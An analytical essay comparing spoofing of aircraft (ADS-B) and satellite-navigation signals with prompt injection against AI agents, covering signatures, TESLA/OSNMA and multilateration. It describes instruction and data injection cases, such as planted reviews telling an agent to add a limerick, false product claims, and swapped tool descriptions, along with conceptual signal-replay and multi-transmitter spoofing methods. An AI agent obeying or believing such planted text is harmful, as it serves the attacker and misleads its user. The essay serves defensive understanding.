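# What spoofing of aircraft and satellite-navigation broadcasts implies for AI agents that trust outside inputs

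## Open broadcasts, AI agents and the trust they place in what they receive

Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) is the radio system that aircraft use to report their identity and position to air traffic controllers and to one another. Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as the American GPS and the European Galileo, broadcast signals that aircraft, ships and phones use to work out their position and the time. Both are open broadcasts. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can send on the same frequencies, and an ordinary civil receiver accepts a well-formed signal without proof of who sent it. Spoofing means sending false signals that a receiver takes for genuine, whereas jamming only blocks the genuine ones. Attackers can spoof both systems, and they now spoof satellite navigation often enough to cause problems for ordinary airline flights.

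AI agents are exposed in a similar way. An agent is a language model that reads inputs and acts through tools, such as a browser, an email account or a command line. Much of what it reads is written by strangers, in web pages, emails and comments that its tools return. Any input path that people outside the operator's control can write to, such as a radio frequency or a comment box, is an open channel. Radio engineers have spent well over a decade on the problem of receivers that have to take input from such channels. What they learned applies to agents only to the extent that the two cases are alike.

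### What an aircraft broadcasts

Primary radar sends out a pulse and times the echo, so it needs nothing from the aircraft. Secondary radar sends a query, and a transponder on board replies. ADS-B needs no query, because each aircraft takes its position and velocity from an onboard GPS receiver and broadcasts them, typically twice a second, to ground stations and any nearby aircraft equipped to receive them (Strohmeier, Lenders and Martinovic, 2013, *On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol*). Lower cost was a large part of the appeal. The same survey quotes official estimates of $10–14 million for a primary radar covering a stretch of en-route airspace, $6 million for a modern secondary radar, and $380,000 for ADS-B.

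Messages on the frequency that airliners use are 112 bits long. Eight bits give the message format and the transponder's capabilities, 24 carry the aircraft's unique address, 56 carry the report, and the last 24 are a checksum. The checksum lets a receiver detect transmission errors and repair up to five wrong bits. But it comes from a fixed public formula, so anyone who composes a false message can compute the correct checksum for it.

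eCFR's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements* lists the 19 items that US law requires aircraft to broadcast, including latitude and longitude, two measures of altitude, velocity, the aircraft's identity and any declared emergency. Five of the items describe the quality of the data. One of these gives the probability that a malfunction on the aircraft will cause it to transmit false or misleading information, which may not exceed one in 100,000 per flight hour. These figures describe the risk of equipment failure, and a forger can include excellent figures in a false broadcast.

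An ADS-B report can be false in two ways. Someone on the ground may forge the message, inventing an aircraft or using the address of a real one. Or the message may be genuine, but sent by an aircraft whose own GNSS receiver has accepted spoofed signals. Verifying that the aircraft sent the message would expose a forgery, but not a false position from a spoofed receiver.

*Ghost in the Air(Traffic)*, Costin and Francillon's early demonstration of ADS-B's weaknesses, concentrates on forgery. The protections they list as missing include a check on who is transmitting, a signature or code to reveal tampering, and a challenge that would expose a replayed recording. They left out GPS spoofing, partly because they expected the integrity checks called for in aviation GPS sensor standards to defeat most such attacks. That expectation is hard to hold now, because *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses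 Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) describes a growing number of spoofing attacks on aircraft and serious concern about them in the industry.

### How a receiver turns arrival times into a position

Each navigation satellite broadcasts a time-stamped signal that also gives the satellite's position. The receiver notes when the signal arrives by its own clock, subtracts the time of sending, and multiplies the difference by the speed of the signal, about 300,000 km per second. ESA's *How existing satellite navigation systems work*, from the European Space Agency, calls the result a pseudo-range, since the receiver calculates it from times and does not measure the distance directly. For satellite number *i*, leaving out small corrections, the pseudo-range is:

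ρᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

Here (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) is the satellite's position, (x, y, z) is the receiver's, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. That clock is cheap compared with the atomic clocks in orbit, so the receiver must solve for b along with its position. *The Navigation Solution*, from Penn State, explains that a receiver working on its own always needs at least four satellites because solving for four unknowns takes four equations.

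Almost everything in the equation comes from outside the receiver. The satellite positions and sending times are in the signal, and the arrival time depends on whichever transmitter the receiver is following. The receiver contributes only its clock, which it corrects using the same signals. So if an attacker supplies signals in the right format, with arrival times that fit some other place, the equations have a valid solution at that place. A shift of one microsecond in an arrival time changes the corresponding range by 300 metres. If all the arrival times shift by the same amount, only b changes, so the receiver computes the right position but the wrong time.

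### Why neither system carries proof of origin

For satellite navigation, proof of origin was mostly an omission. The military version of GPS has encryption, while civilian signals go out in the clear, as press coverage collected by the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory points out. According to Inside GNSS's *Signal Authentication*, security was simply not an initial design consideration for civil GPS, any more than it was for the Internet. (Galileo has since added a signing scheme for civil users.)

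Regulators knew that ADS-B could be spoofed and judged the risk tolerable. When the FAA (2010), the US aviation regulator, made the system compulsory in much of American airspace, several commenters raised security concerns. The agency answered that ADS-B would be no easier to spoof than the secondary radar already in use, where spoofing was very rare. It said that controllers' displays would combine ADS-B with primary and secondary radar, and that the automation would reveal any target on which the sources disagreed. It added that encryption would unnecessarily limit international use. According to the trade magazine Aerospace America, trusting all the world's air navigation services to manage encryption keys also looked too daunting.

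The objection to encryption is weaker than it sounds, because a signature can prove who sent a message and leave it readable by everyone. The difficulty with keys applies to signatures too, however. The fused display was a real defence, at least where radar coverage remained. The FAA's reasoning about shared failure is more doubtful. The rule lets an aircraft use one position source for both navigation and surveillance, and the agency accepted that dependency because each function had an independent backup. It specifically considered the failure of a satellite source, but a spoofed source keeps delivering believable positions, so nobody has a clear reason to switch to the backup.

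ADS-B messages remain unsigned. *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a working document for an Internet standards body, proposes a way to authenticate them and describes the deployed system as relatively easy to spoof with readily available hardware and software.

### How an AI agent works

The term "AI agent" has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The Forum uses the term for a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal on a user's behalf. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe the mechanism as a model calling tools in a loop.

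Suppose a user asks an agent to find the best-reviewed kettle in an online shop and put it in the basket. The software around the model keeps a context, which is the text that the model reads at every step. The context begins with the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and the user's request. The model first produces a tool call to open the shop's page. The software carries out the call and adds the page's text, including all the reviews, to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and produces the next call. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete.

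An AI agent's weak point is that all its inputs share one context. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary programs, which have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. The agent's model processes trusted text from the developer and user and untrusted text from web pages as a single sequence, with only textual markers to separate them.

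Blocking all outside text is not a workable defence for AI agents, because some tasks depend on it. Wang and colleagues stress these "context-dependent tasks", in which the agent has permission to decide what to do from what it finds along the way. Most test suites leave such tasks out, so a defence that suppresses outside content looks better in testing than it would in use. A navigation receiver is in the same position, though this parallel is an inference and not a finding of theirs. The receiver could avoid spoofing by ignoring all satellite signals, but it would then be useless for navigation.

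### Planted instructions and planted data

Prompt injection is the general name for attacks that plant text where a model will read it. Two kinds need to be distinguished, and both could affect an agent choosing a kettle. In instruction injection, a reviewer adds a line telling any AI assistant to end its reply with a limerick, and the agent obeys. In data injection, a reviewer falsely writes that the most popular kettle has gone out of production. The agent still does what the user asked, but it relies on the false claim and picks another kettle.

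Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, give a formal version of the distinction for a narrower case, in which the planted text passes for trusted data. Let I stand for the instructions, T for trusted data such as the sender's address that an email service attaches to a message, U for untrusted data such as the body of the message, and A for the attacker's text. The sign ‖ means that one text sits inside another. The attacker can only ever write into U. In slightly simplified notation, instruction injection succeeds when

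LLM(I, T, U‖A) ≈ LLM(I‖A, T, U)

so that the model behaves almost as if the attacker's words were part of its instructions. What Choi and colleagues call agent data injection succeeds when

LLM(I, T, U‖A) ≈ LLM(I, T‖A, U)

so that the model behaves almost as if the attacker's words were trusted data. In the shop, that would be a review whose text the model mistakes for the shop's own stock record. The false review in the earlier example is cruder. The model knows that it is reading a customer's opinion and believes it anyway.

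Data injection is the closer match to GNSS spoofing, because a spoofed receiver correctly processes false inputs rather than following an attacker's instructions. It then passes the result to a pilot or autopilot, which uses it as normal. *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) also classes GPS spoofing as a false data injection attack, one that corrupts sensor readings so that undetected errors enter a system's estimate of its own state. A forged ADS-B message that uses another aircraft's address looks more like the narrower attack of Choi and colleagues, since it falsifies the field that identifies which aircraft sent the report.

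Much of the work on defending agents aims to keep outside text from acting as an instruction. Choi and colleagues argue that the design of such defences makes them miss data injection, because the planted text never needs to become an instruction. Instructions and data are also hard to separate cleanly in practice. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which works as much by misleading as by giving commands. Christodorescu and colleagues add that some outside text should change what an agent does, such as the documentation an agent reads to learn how to use a tool.

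### The attacker and the defences

From here on, we assume the attacker can write to the open channel but do little else. In the radio case, that means transmitting on the right frequency. In the agent case, as in Choi and colleagues' threat model, the attacker can post a comment or send an email that the agent will later read, but cannot change the agent, its system prompt or the user's request. The attacker also cannot alter the operator's own equipment or software, or break cryptography, and so cannot forge a signature without the key. These assumptions exclude dishonest insiders and compromised tools, which are real problems but have different remedies. The attacker may be adaptive, meaning they know the defence and shape the attack to pass it.

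Researchers have tried three broad defences against such an attacker. Authentication, usually by digital signature, gives evidence of who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but does not show that the message is true. For agents, it goes together with provenance, the record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. Cross-source checks compare a claim with other sources or sensors that should agree with it. The FAA's fused display compares ADS-B with radar, and an agent might look for the same fact on a second site. Plausibility monitoring flags inputs that break physical limits or depart from a model of normal behaviour, such as an aircraft that jumps 50 km in half a second or an invoice for a hundred times the usual sum.

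### How far the comparison goes

No published work appears to compare radio spoofing with prompt injection. The closest is *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 Schneier on Security essay in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier compares prompt injection with telephone fraud. In the 1960s, a caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an American pay phone could make free calls, because the network carried its control signals on the same line as the voices. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the weakness lasted until a new signalling system, standard by the 1980s, moved the control signals to a separate channel. Schneier doubts that language models can separate control signals from data in this way, at least for now, because much of their usefulness comes from letting data change their behaviour.

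The comparison fits instruction injection very well but is less useful for data injection. A separate control channel stopped the whistling but did nothing about callers who lied to the person at the other end. Similarly, an agent with a perfect barrier between instructions and data would still read the false review and pick the wrong kettle. The radio research is more useful for this problem. The pairings below are inferences from the two fields.

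| In radio | For AI agents |
|---|---|
| Open frequency | Web pages, emails, comments and tool results that outsiders can write to |
| GNSS spoofing | Data injection |
| Forged ADS-B message under a real aircraft's address | Planted text that passes for trusted data, such as a false sender |
| Honest aircraft reporting a spoofed position | Honest tool or website passing on planted content |
| Signed broadcast | Signed data, or data with a provenance record |
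| Radar or inertial sensors as a check on GNSS | A second source that the attacker cannot also write to |
| Limits on speed and acceleration | Limits on amounts, formats and usual behaviour |
| No close counterpart | Instruction injection |

The last row shows one of two large differences. A navigation receiver computes with numbers, so even a false signal can only make it output a position and a time. A language model may follow instructions in the text it reads, so a hostile input can replace its task as well as give it false facts. Training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a safeguard that holds 99% of the time leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. Instructions can also arrive through a camera. Schneier asks whether anyone could trust an AI traffic camera if a person could make it ignore a number plate by holding up a carefully worded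 sign.

The other difference favours radio engineers, who can measure a signal's physical properties. A real signal arrives from a particular direction, at a particular strength and after a particular delay, and an attacker transmitting from the ground instead of from the satellite's position has to work to imitate these. Text has no direction of arrival, and a forged sentence can match a genuine one character for character. An agent therefore needs a substitute for any radio defence that relies on such measurements. The most likely substitute is a record, kept by other software, of where the text came from, but that record is only as reliable as the software's resistance to the same attacker.

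## What a digital signature proves, and what it cannot

The obvious fix for an open channel is for honest senders to sign their messages. Galileo has done this for part of its civil signal since July 2025, and engineers have proposed it for ADS-B. Much of the email and some of the images that AI agents process are already signed, and developers have begun to propose signing the descriptions of the tools that agents use.

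Before relying on a message, a recipient needs to know who sent it, whether anyone altered it on the way, whether it is fresh, and whether it is true. A valid signature establishes the first two, provided the signing key belongs to the claimed sender and nobody else has it. Confirming that the message is fresh also requires a clock or a reply from the sender, and confirming that it is true requires evidence from another source.

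### Signatures and message authentication codes

A digital signature scheme consists of three algorithms, which *A Lightweight Post-Quantum Authentication Framework for 5G Base Station Bootstrapping* (2026) defines in the standard way. KeyGen produces a secret key sk and a matching public key PK. Sign uses the secret key to compute a signature σ for a message m, and Verify uses the public key to check it:

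σ = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(PK, m, σ) = 1 if σ is a valid signature on m, and 0 otherwise

Only the holder of the secret key sk can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key PK can check one. The check fails if even a single character of the message m is changed. Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, explain that a signature scheme is secure if an attacker who has collected many valid signatures, on messages of their own choosing, still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid signature on a new message. This definition covers only new messages, so it doesn't rule out an attacker sending an old message again with its old signature.

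A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key, which the sender and receiver share. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation and compares the results. MACs are compact and quick to compute, but anyone who can check a tag can also make one. This is harmless between two parties who trust each other, but if a satellite broadcast to billions of phones relied on one shared key, anyone who extracted it from a single phone could forge messages to all the others.

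Signatures avoid this problem, but they are long. Galileo's designers had only reserved fields in the existing message to work with. According to the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025), these fields carry 600 bits from each participating satellite every 30 seconds. A common type of elliptic-curve signature is 512 bits long, so one signature would use up more than 25 seconds of that capacity. It is also over four times as long as an entire ADS-B message.

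### How TESLA works

TESLA (Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication) lets a broadcaster use short MAC tags without letting receivers forge messages, because the broadcaster keeps each key secret until the messages it protects have arrived.

1. Before starting, the sender picks a random key Kₙ and applies a one-way function F to it repeatedly, so that Kₙ₋₁ = F(Kₙ), and so on down to K₀. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Someone who has K₅ can work out K₄ but not K₆.
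2. The sender publishes K₀, the root key, with an ordinary digital signature. The whole chain needs only this one long signature.
3. The sender then uses the keys in the opposite order, starting with K₁. During time interval j, it broadcasts a message with a tag computed from Kⱼ, which is still secret. The receiver stores both.
4. After a fixed delay, the sender broadcasts Kⱼ. The receiver applies F to the key to confirm that it leads back to K₀, recomputes the tag and accepts the message if the two tags match.

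Lost transmissions do little damage. A receiver that misses K₅ can compute it from K₆ and then check the messages it has stored.

The weak point is the receiver's clock. Fernandez-Hernandez, Walter and colleagues explain in *Independent Time Synchronization for Resilient GNSS Receivers* that the authentication comes from the delay in releasing the key, because only the sender can compute a valid tag until the key is public. If a receiver's clock is too far behind, an attacker can wait for the key, tag a false message correctly and deliver it while the receiver still treats the key as secret.

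The receiver therefore has to check the time before it trusts a tag. Let t_ref be the time on its own clock, B the most by which that clock could be wrong, t_sig the time stated in the signal, and T_L the delay between a tag and its key. The receiver may go ahead only if

t_ref − t_sig < T_L − B

With a 30-second delay (T_L) and a clock error of up to 5 seconds (B), the receiver can accept a signal that appears less than 25 seconds old. Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues show that a forgery made with a disclosed key always fails this test, as long as the clock error stays within B. A clock that runs fast can't let a forgery through, but it can cause false alarms unless B is less than half of T_L.

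Setting the clock from the satellites, as receivers normally do, would be circular. In the original TESLA design, the receiver could request the time from the sender and get a signed reply. Navigation satellites can't respond to such requests, so the receiver needs a clock that doesn't depend on them. *Time Synchronization of TESLA-enabled GNSS Receivers* (2024) presents algorithms for managing such a clock, to address weaknesses in TESLA when it is used on a one-way channel.

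### What Galileo signs

Galileo's version of TESLA is Open Service Navigation Message Authentication, or OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* gives 24 July 2025 as the date it became operational, after more than three and a half years of public testing. A receiver verifies the root key's signature, then the current chain key, then the navigation message's tag. Its clock must be accurate to within 30 to 300 seconds, depending on the operating mode. The initial service requires at least 40 tag bits for each set of navigation data, so a random guess has about a one in 1.1 trillion chance of matching. Only some satellites transmit tags at a time, but those tags can also cover data from the others.

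OSNMA authenticates navigation data, including the satellites' orbits and clock corrections, but not the ranging signal. A receiver can use it to confirm the satellite positions and transmission times in the pseudo-range equation, but not whether the signals arrived when they should have.

Authentic data may also be bad. Under the European Union's service definition, OSNMA will authenticate messages from satellites in service whether their status is healthy, marginal or unhealthy. This is sensible because a receiver needs to know that a warning about a faulty satellite is genuine. But it would be a serious mistake for a receiver to treat a valid tag as evidence that the data is good.

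The same document limits OSNMA to non-safety-critical uses, where poor performance could not injure anyone, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. An airliner therefore could not rely on OSNMA alone to protect its position. The European Union also does not guarantee that the position a receiver computes is authentic, since that depends on how the manufacturer built the receiver, and the Union currently has no plans to certify receivers. The European GNSS Service Centre reports in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that manufacturers are nonetheless building the service into commercial products worldwide.

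### Genuine signals that arrive late

Narula and Humphreys proved that the gap in arrival times is a limit of one-way broadcasting in general, whatever the quality of the cryptography. In their model, station B sets its clock from signals sent by station A. B knows the time of sending, t_A, and has an estimate τ̄ of how long the signal takes to travel. It notes the arrival time z on its own clock and estimates its clock offset as

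Δ̂ = t_A + τ̄ − z

Suppose an attacker captures the signal and replays it with an extra delay d, strongly enough to drown out the original. The arrival time z increases by d, and the estimated offset falls by d. B would have computed the same offset if nobody had interfered and its clock had been fast by d. The signature is valid in both cases because the delayed signal is an exact copy of the real one, so B can't tell the two cases apart without other information.

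The proof assumes a strong attacker, who knows the protocol and both stations' positions, can stand anywhere between or around them, has antennas as precise as the attack requires and can make the false signal override the real one. The attacker cannot break the cryptography or send a signal faster than light. B's time estimate relies on no assumptions about how its clock drifts. Real attackers are usually weaker, and receivers can check for sudden jumps in time or signal strength. Narula and Humphreys accept that such checks make the attack harder to hide, but they claim that no one-way system can guarantee the right time against an attacker this strong.

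Two-way contact can provide that guarantee if three conditions hold. Both stations must send unpredictable signals, so that nobody can forge either station's signals in advance. The signals must take the fastest possible path, to within the largest timing error the user can accept. A must know how long the round trip should take, including B's processing time, and be able to measure it to the same precision.

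Suppose the largest acceptable error is one microsecond and the attacker delays A's signal by two. B's reply reaches A two microseconds late, and A raises the alarm. To hide the delay, the attacker would have to make the reply arrive two microseconds early, either by forging it before B sends it or by transmitting it faster than light. Narula and Humphreys prove that the attacker's chance of success is negligible if ordinary measurement errors are small enough. But two-way communication isn't sufficient by itself. The Precision Time Protocol, a widely used two-way system, assumes that signals take equally long in both directions, so an attacker who delays only one direction can corrupt the result.

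Satellite navigation is unlikely to adopt this remedy for the public. Galileo alone has more than 4.5 billion users, according to the European GNSS Service Centre, and it can serve that many because none of them has to transmit anything. Most AI agents are better placed to use the remedy, though this is an inference from the radio work. An agent's software can usually contact a sender, supply a fresh random number and require a signed answer that includes it. An old recording cannot pass that test, but a fresh signed answer could still be false.

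An attacker who delays satellite signals by unequal amounts can change the position a receiver computes. In *Cryptography Is Not Enough* (2022), Motallebighomi, Sathaye and colleagues built a system that receives genuine satellite signals near the victim and retransmits them with a separate delay for each satellite, leaving the messages unchanged. A commercial receiver and a software receiver both computed false positions, as much as 4,000 km from the true one. The process added less than 24 milliseconds. A receiver running OSNMA tolerates clock errors of at least 30 seconds, so the signals would arrive well before the keys needed to authenticate them were released.

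These tests used conventional signals without authentication, since commercial receivers at the time could not check the tags. Motallebighomi and colleagues also assumed that the receiver had no other way of detecting spoofing. Their work is therefore good evidence of what cryptography leaves unprotected, but weaker evidence of how a modern receiver that combines several kinds of check would perform. *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)*, from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service, describes the authenticated signals as unpredictable and difficult to replay. Both accounts can be right, because the tags force an attacker to work in real time with genuine messages, which is harder than inventing messages in advance but, as Motallebighomi and colleagues showed, still feasible.

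### Protecting the ranging signal

The next step is to authenticate the ranging code, a long pattern that each satellite broadcasts and receivers use to measure distance. A receiver times the signal's arrival by lining up its own copy of the code with the one it receives. The codes for ordinary civil signals are public.

Galileo's planned Signal Authentication Service (SAS) encrypts the code on one of its signals. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025), users download short sections of the secret code from the internet, in a form that only future OSNMA keys can unlock. The receiver records the satellite signal, waits for the key, unlocks the section and looks for it in the recording. It can then measure its range to the satellite without storing a long-term secret. Because the receiver has to wait for the key, SAS does not authenticate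 in real time.

On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours. Receivers in Norway and the Netherlands used it to compute their positions, the first time anyone had done so under real-world conditions, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026). The Norwegian test took place at Jammertest, an annual event where the authorities jam and spoof participants' equipment. SAS is not yet in service. ESA expects validation in 2027, and EUSPA's *Beyond OSNMA* slides give early 2027 as the target for starting the initial service.

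The American equivalent, Chimera, hides small markers in a ranging code that is otherwise public. The receiver records the signal, gets the key shortly afterwards and checks whether the right markers were in the right places, as Cole and Shah (2026) explain in *Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS) Fast Channel Chimera Marker Key Package*, a working draft for an Internet standards body. Keys arrive every few seconds over a network connection, or every few minutes in the satellite signal itself. Chimera is one of the experiments on NTS-3, a US military test satellite. Albon (2025) reported the satellite's launch in August 2025 in *Space Force launches satellite to explore new GPS technology*.

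Civil GPS authentication is still at the planning stage. *DOT Liaisons to the GPS Enterprise* (Hansen and Skalski, 2026), a set of slides from the US Department of Transportation, describes two approaches. One would authenticate both data and ranging within the newer civil signals. The other would authenticate the navigation data of existing signals through a separate channel, without changes to the satellites.

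ESA's head of engineering for Galileo says that signal and message authentication together will let users know they can trust the position on their device. That claim goes further than the service definition, which describes the planned services as security mechanisms and does not guarantee the position. Narula and Humphreys's result supports the more cautious wording. An encrypted code makes a false signal much harder to construct, but a delayed copy of an encrypted signal is still valid.

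### A signed report from a spoofed aircraft

Researchers have proposed several ways to sign ADS-B messages. *Toward Realization of Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) describes one that uses short signatures without certificates, to suit ADS-B's small messages, and another called CABBA, which aims to work with existing equipment and use little bandwidth. The Internet draft by Moskowitz and colleagues is a more recent attempt. Others have suggested TESLA, both for ADS-B and for the similar system that ships use. *TBRD* (2025), which applies TESLA to the identification broadcasts of drones, notes that none of these industries has widely adopted it.

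Key management is as much an obstacle here as it was for encryption, since every aircraft would need its own key. TESLA's delay is also awkward because an airliner covers about 250 metres a second. If each key came five seconds after its message, the aircraft would have flown more than a kilometre before a controller could verify the report.

Even if airlines and regulators solved all of this, an airliner could still fly through a region where someone is spoofing GPS, and its receiver would compute a position 60 km east of the true one. The transponder would put that position into an ADS-B report, add the time and sign it with the aircraft's key.

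A ground station checks the report it receives. The signature matches the airliner's public key, so the airliner sent the report and the contents have not changed since the transponder signed them. The time in the report agrees with the station's clock, so the report is recent. Although every check gave the correct result, the aircraft is 60 km from the position in the report.

OSNMA on the aircraft's receiver would not necessarily help, since an attacker who changed only the signals' arrival times would leave the navigation messages intact. The ground station could then receive a properly signed report, based on properly authenticated satellite data, that gave the wrong position. Authentication might even do some harm if the controller's screen marked the report as verified and the controller gave less attention to radar data showing a different position.

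### What signatures tell an AI agent

Agents can encounter at least three kinds of signed material. Mail servers sign most legitimate email using DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), with a key that belongs to the sender's domain, such as example.com. Images and other media may carry Content Credentials, a signed record of how the file was made and edited, in a format from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Several proposals would also have publishers sign tool descriptions, the texts that describe what a tool does and how a model can call it.

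| | Who sent it? | Was it altered? | Is it fresh? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email signed with DKIM | Shows the domain, but not the person | Reveals changes to the parts the server signed | Only if the signer sets an expiry time and the recipient enforces it | Not shown |
| Image with Content Credentials | Shows who holds the signing certificate, often a camera or software maker | Reveals changes made since signing | A trusted timestamp, if there is one, shows that the signature existed by a certain date | Not shown |
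| Signed tool description | Shows the publisher | Reveals changes made since signing | Only if the agent's software rejects outdated versions | Not shown |

The spoofed airliner has a close counterpart in email. Suppose a user's agent reads notifications from a software forum. An attacker posts a comment with a false claim, and the forum emails it to the user. The forum's server signs the email, as it signs all its mail. The agent's software can verify that the message came from the forum, that nobody altered it and that it is a minute old. The signature also covers the attacker's words. The attacker didn't have to forge anything or steal a key, because the forum itself sent the comment in good faith.

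Cameras have the same problem. A camera that adds Content Credentials will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a picture on a screen, and the credentials will accurately record the device and the edits. The C2PA specification is not designed to establish whether content is true. Credentials can still be very useful, for example when they show that a picture came from a news agency the reader has grounds to trust.

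If a user approves a tool with a signed description and somebody later swaps that description for one with hidden instructions, the signature check will fail. But the check doesn't show whether the original description was accurate, or whether the program behind it has since changed. It also doesn't cover what the tool returns, and even a search tool that works as described will return pages written by strangers.

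Unlike navigation receivers, agents also have to determine whether the sender has the authority to give them instructions. A signature can show that an email came from a supplier, but a supplier entitled to state its prices may not be entitled to tell the agent to pay an invoice. The operator has to set those permissions separately. If the agent obeyed any signed message, signatures would make instruction injection easier for everyone who had a key.

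Ordinary software should verify the signature and enforce the result outside the model's context. If the result is only a line of text saying that the signature is valid, an attacker can write the same line in a web page. Keeping provenance labels reliable inside an agent is a separate problem from verifying signatures when messages arrive.

### Whose keys, and what to do without them

A signature check has to start from a key that the verifier already trusts. Galileo uses a hierarchy of certificates, headed by an authority for the European space programme. The receiver also stores the root of a Merkle tree, a structure of hashes. It uses this short value to confirm new public keys sent by satellite. The European Union expects to replace the value no more than about once every ten years. This is manageable because there is a single signer and everyone knows who it should be.

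An agent reading the open internet may encounter thousands of signers in a week. Anyone can register a domain and send properly signed email from it, including a fraudster whose domain differs from a bank's by one letter. The signature check on that email will pass, because the email did come from the fraudster's domain. The operator should probably keep the list of which domains, publishers and certificate authorities to trust for which purposes. Leaving that decision to the model is less safe, because an attacker who can write to its context can try to talk it into trusting a new key. However, keeping the list gives the operator a good deal of power over whose information reaches the user.

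Someone who steals a signing key can make valid signatures with it. In TESLA, someone who stole a key from late in the chain could compute all the earlier ones and forge messages until the operator abandoned the chain or the stolen key expired. For Galileo, the European GNSS Service Centre publishes notices when it revokes a public key or a key chain, and the satellites can broadcast an authenticated alert that tells receivers to stop using OSNMA. But revocation protects only those who learn of it, so an agent that relies on a saved copy of a tool's certificate may keep accepting a key that its owner revoked months ago. Wrongly issued credentials cause a similar problem because they also pass the checks.

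The largest practical obstacle for agents is that most honest content has no signature from its author. A secure web connection authenticates the website, but people who post reviews there do not sign them. Many platforms also strip Content Credentials from images when users upload them, so a missing credential is weak evidence of fraud. An agent that refused everything unsigned would therefore lose almost as much useful information as one that blocked all outside text. But if the agent treats unsigned text the same as signed text, an attacker can avoid the signature check by leaving the signature off.

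A more workable rule would require a signature only when the stakes are high. An agent could read unsigned reviews to draw up a shortlist, but accept new bank details only from a signed message that it had confirmed with the supplier. This rule is a suggestion based on the comparison with radio, and it works only if the operator can say in advance which facts are dangerous to get wrong.

When authentication fails, a navigation receiver must also choose between giving no position and using signals it cannot verify, perhaps mixed with a few that it can. An attacker can force this choice by jamming, without forging anything. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026), from a foundation that campaigns for more resilient navigation, reports a Finnish study which found that strong jamming can overcome and degrade OSNMA, Galileo's authentication service.

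## How many independent sources a cross-check needs

The airliner in the earlier example sent a properly signed report that placed it 60 km east of its true position. The timing of its transmission could have exposed the error. Radio messages take time to travel, so when one reaches a ground receiver depends on where the sender is, whatever position the message contains. Several receivers at known locations can compare arrival times to test a reported position, a technique called multilateration. *Universal Spoofing of Real-World Aircraft Multilateration* (Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the most popular practical way to verify ADS-B reports so far, and as on its way to replacing traditional radar in many countries.

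Multilateration can fail if an attacker controls enough of the measurements. The same is true of any cross-check, including an agent's search for a second web page that confirms the first.

### How multilateration tests a position

Suppose an aircraft sends a message at time t, from a distance R_A from receiver A and R_B from receiver B. With c as the speed of light, the arrival times are:

t_A = t + R_A/c

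t_B = t + R_B/c

The ground stations don't know t, but subtracting one equation from the other removes it:

t_A − t_B = (R_A − R_B)/c

Light travels about 0.3 km per microsecond. Suppose the airliner reports a position 15 km farther from A than from B. If the report were true, the message would reach A 50 microseconds after it reached B. But the airliner is actually equally far from both, so the message reaches them at the same moment and the report fails the test.

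A single time difference does not fix a sender's position, because many points could produce it. On a flat map, these points form a hyperbola. Schäfer (2018), in *Mobility Improves the Security of Location Awareness in Wireless Networks*, explains that finding an unknown sender takes three receivers in two dimensions and four in three. Checking a claimed position can take fewer. Two receivers are enough to reject many false claims, although a forger transmitting from the same hyperbola as the claimed position would pass.

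Even four receivers are often unavailable. *Towards Security-Optimized Placement of ADS-B Sensors* (Darabseh and Pöpper, 2022) cites a finding that only 44% of ADS-B messages in central Europe reach four or more sensors. Volunteers put up many of these sensors where they live, so some areas have far more than they need and others have none. Darabseh and Pöpper treat this as a security problem because a forger can succeed where there are too few sensors for a cross-check.

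The layout of the receivers matters as well as their number. Engineers measure its effect with the geometric dilution of precision, the factor by which it multiplies timing errors. At a factor of 5, timing errors equivalent to 20 metres become a position error of about 100 metres. The factor is high when receivers are close together or in a line. Ground receivers also tend to be at similar heights, which makes them poor at measuring an aircraft's altitude.

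Multilateration needs receivers whose clocks agree to within a few nanoseconds, and those clocks commonly get the time from GPS. A system meant to catch errors in satellite navigation may therefore depend on satellite navigation itself. Someone who disrupted GPS around the ground stations could weaken the check just when controllers needed it, unless the stations had another source of time.

### Attackers with several transmitters

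The usual argument for multilateration assumes that the attacker has one transmitter. Its signal spreads out from a single point, and the differences in its arrival times at the receivers reveal where that point is. Moser, Leu and colleagues (2016), in *Investigation of multi-device location spoofing attacks on air traffic control*, considered an attacker with several coordinated transmitters in different places. Each receiver gets its own copy of the false message, timed to arrive when a message from the invented aircraft would. They tried this against the OpenSky Network, a research network that collects aircraft signals from volunteers' receivers. The timing errors of the false signals were indistinguishable from those of real aircraft.

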